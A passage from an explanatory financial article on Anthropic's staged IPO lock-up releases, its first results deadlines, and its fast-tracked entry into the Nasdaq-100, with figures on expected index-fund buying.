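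Employees may not be able to sell on every release date. Many listed companies forbid staff to trade in the weeks before results, when staff may know the figures. If Anthropic does the same and makes no exception for these releases, its employees would probably have to wait until after the annual results to sell shares released in January and February.

### Longer or shorter than 180 days?

In late August, people familiar with the process said Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The usual period is 180 days, according to The Standard's summary of that story in *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. A standard lock-up would have ended for everyone on Monday 17 May 2027.

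The final terms are looser than that at the start and stricter at the end. Staff could sell on the first day, and about a tenth of the locked-up shares will be free by 2 February. But nearly four-fifths will still be locked up even after the release that follows the annual results. MarketWatch describes releases continuing over the next year, so some holders will wait well over 180 days. The August report was therefore right about the longest waits, but not all holders have to wait longer.

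The same report said that Anthropic might let existing shareholders sell in the IPO itself. Anthropic did, but only the co-founders sold. SpaceX and the chipmaker Cerebras, the year's other big technology listings, had not allowed such sales.

Releasing shares in stages avoids a single day on which billions become available, but investors have to expect new sellers for months. Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, argued that this supply could hold down the share price. By 2 February, the number of freely tradable shares will have grown from 1.127 billion to about 2.75 billion.

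Kramer acknowledged that holders who are allowed to sell do not have to. The stock closed at $88.30 on the day the article appeared and gained 37% over the next two weeks. The gain does not refute the argument, because none of the dated releases had happened yet. The first test will be the release on 15 December, a day after the underwriters' analysts are likely to publish.

### The first results

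Anthropic's first results as a listed company will cover the fourth quarter and the whole of 2026. It does not have to file a separate report on the third quarter, since the prospectus already included those accounts.

Anthropic has until Wednesday 31 March 2027 to file its annual report, 90 days after the end of the year. The SEC gives large established companies 60 days, but Anthropic is too new to count as one. On its Form S-1, it ticked the box for a "non-accelerated filer", the category with the most time.

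Anthropic will probably publish its results sooner. Most large American companies report between late January and the end of February, and Anthropic finished its September accounts in 33 days. The same pace would mean 2 February, but a full-year audit takes longer than a quarterly review, so late February or March is more likely. Employees and early investors have reason to hope for an early date, because the release of 1.7 billion shares depends on the results.

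The report on the first quarter of 2027 is due 45 days after the quarter ends. The 45th day is Saturday 15 May, so the deadline moves to Monday 17 May.

### Entry into the Nasdaq-100

The Nasdaq-100 is an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies listed on Nasdaq. Nasdaq announced late on Thursday 3 December that Anthropic would join the index before trading opens on Monday 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). SpaceX had joined under the same fast-track rules earlier in the year.

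Under these rules, a large enough newly listed company can join the index after as few as 15 trading days. Anthropic's 15th trading day is Thursday 10 December. Nasdaq chose a date seven trading days later, when the yearly changes to the index take effect. It is due to announce the other changes on 11 December and rebalance the index on Friday 18 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Could Join Nasdaq-100 as CoreWeave’s Status Awaits Review* (2026).

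More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). They have to own Anthropic's shares once it joins the index, so they will probably do most of their buying around the close on 18 December.

Estimates of how much the funds will buy differ by a factor of two. Inquisitr relays a figure of about $6 billion, including $4.5 billion from a single fund, Invesco QQQ. JPMorgan, one of the underwriters, expects more than $12 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. At the closing price of 3 December, those figures equal about 50 million and 100 million shares. The larger number is a third of what holders may sell from 15 December, three trading days before the funds buy.

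Parekh, a technology commentator, compares the funds to force-fed geese because they must buy the stock regardless of price. Before the fast-track rules, a new stock usually had to wait much longer to join the index, which gave the market time to settle on a value. The argument for early entry is that an index of Nasdaq's largest companies would be misleading without one worth more than $1 trillion. Both arguments have some force here, because Anthropic is clearly big enough, but its price had moved so much in its first two weeks that a few more days of trading are unlikely to have settled it.

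The S&P 500, which far more money tracks, has traditionally had stricter rules. It has required 12 months of trading, a profit over the latest four quarters combined, and a profit in the most recent quarter. Under those rules, Anthropic could not join before November 2027. Its large loss from the third quarter of 2026 would no longer count by then, but the company would still need to have made a profit over the following four quarters.
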